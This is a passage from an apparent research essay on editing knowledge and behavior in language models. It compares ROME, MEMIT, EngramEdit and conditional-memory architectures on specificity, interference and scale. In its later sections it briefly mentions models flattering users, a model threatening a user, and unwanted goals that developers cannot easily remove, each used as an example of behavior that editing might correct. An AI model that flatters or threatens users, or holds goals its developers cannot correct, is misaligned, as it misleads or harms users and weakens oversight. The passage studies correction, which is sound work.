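| Plain fine-tuning of the subject's entries | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Plain fine-tuning of the table was as specific as EngramEdit, so much of the specificity is probably due to the architecture. The high paraphrase score comes from the rewordings and the joint solution.

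These are among the best editing results so far, but they come from one model, and the entries are looked up by a piece of text rather than by a fact. A question about the Eiffel Tower's height retrieves the same entries as one about its city. CounterFact's specificity prompts don't test for this because they ask about other subjects. The French name, "La tour Eiffel", leads to different entries.

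Addressable memory may also help with facts that follow from an edit. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) trained small models on an artificial set of linked facts, edited the first fact in a two-step chain, and checked whether the answer to the whole question changed to match. Among successful edits, the answer changed correctly in 71 to 96 percent of cases in models with a shared memory that several layers read, 4 to 30 percent in models that ran the same layers repeatedly without a memory, and at most 3 percent in ordinary transformers.

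A likely reason is that the ordinary transformers had memorized the answers to whole questions separately, while the memory models looked up each step. Even in the memory models, facts stored at the same site as the edited one changed in 5 to 50 percent of cases. Niu doesn't claim that the result extends to models trained on natural language.

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) argues for keeping the authoritative version of knowledge out of the weights. Once a fact is in the weights, its source and conditions are no longer attached to it, so nobody can cite, audit or cleanly retract it. The paper proposes keeping explicit records and regenerating any encoded version from them for each new model. The records would then serve as the source code and the weights as the compiled program.

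### Is source code a fair standard?

In one respect, the comparison is too hard on weight edits. Patches also cause faults elsewhere and miss duplicated code, so a benchmark that requires every consequence of an edit to follow automatically sets a higher standard than many patches meet. It may also be fairer to compare trained weights with a compiled program whose source code is lost, because engineers find such a program hard to patch.

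The larger difference is in what people can do when a change goes wrong. A programmer can trace which functions use the changed line and test only those. In an ordinary MLP layer, as Goyal and colleagues note, every weight takes part in processing every token, so someone editing weights cannot narrow the tests in this way.

Anand looked for the faulty change the way a programmer might, by undoing changes one by one. MEMIT had changed five matrices in Qwen, which together cut the spread of the model's preferences on false passages to 62 percent of normal. Each layer's change applied alone left the spread between 97 and 103 percent, so each looked harmless. Removing any one change from the full set raised the spread only to between 79 and 85 percent. Some faults in source code also appear only when several changes act together, but a programmer can then read the code to see how they interact.

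Conditional memory narrows this gap because it comes close to letting developers trace a fault and revert the patch that caused it. Cai and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of new errors on unrelated questions involved an entry they had changed. Switching off the changes for one fact largely removed that edit, while switching off the same number of other changes didn't affect it.

### Evidence from larger models

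Most editing studies use open models of about 1 to 14 billion weights. *SUIT* (2025) tested its method on a larger model and found that earlier methods had no published results or tuned settings for that scale. It reused the settings for Llama 3 8B and got the best overall score, but the test covered only 500 edits. MEMIT's original tests included a model with 20 billion weights, and *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* tests models with up to 72 billion.

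It isn't clear whether editing should do more or less damage to larger models. Hu and colleagues generally found less overlap between facts in larger models, which should reduce interference. But in tests with MEND, larger models lost more ability from the same number of edits. None of these studies edits the leading companies' strongest models, whose weights are not public.

### From facts to behavior

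A developer who wants a model to stop flattering users has no subject whose last token could supply a key for ROME. Flattery can begin anywhere in a reply, and thousands of different replies would be acceptable instead. The nearest case in the editing literature is *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), which corrected a model's common-sense judgments. It had to search among the subject, verb and object for the best token to edit, but each judgment had a right answer to check the edit against.

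The failures that come from storing a fact under a name, such as those on reversed questions, may therefore not carry over to edits of behavior. Interference is more likely to carry over because it comes from changing shared weights, whatever the purpose of the edit, and Anand found similar harm from LoRA and MEMIT. Tests of behavior could also miss remnants of the old behavior, just as an edited model may write the new answer but still choose the old one.

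A broad habit may be easier to change than a single fact, since the developer wants the change to apply everywhere. For example, Ilharco and colleagues made a language model produce less toxic text by subtracting a task vector from its weights. This edit didn't target a particular subject or require a single correct answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that AI systems are grown rather than crafted. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts billions of weights, but they don't choose what the weights come to represent. When a model threatens a user, there is no line of code to find and correct. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this argument above all to goals, saying that a developer can't simply remove unwanted ones.

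A good reply is that people can change things they have grown without understanding every part. Developers alter a model's behavior by training it further, and ROME shows that they can sometimes predict which weights to change to produce a particular answer. They can also choose an architecture in which training stores knowledge where it is easier to edit.

Editing results refute the strongest version of the argument, that nobody can make a targeted change, but they support the weaker version rather well. ROME computes its new value by gradient descent, and no one can read the result. Researchers found most side effects by testing edited models, sometimes years after a method had come into use, and a successful edit was poor evidence of where the model had stored the fact. The better results with conditional memory do support the reply, but they depend on knowing which words will call up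 the fact, and nobody has a comparable list of words for an unwanted goal.
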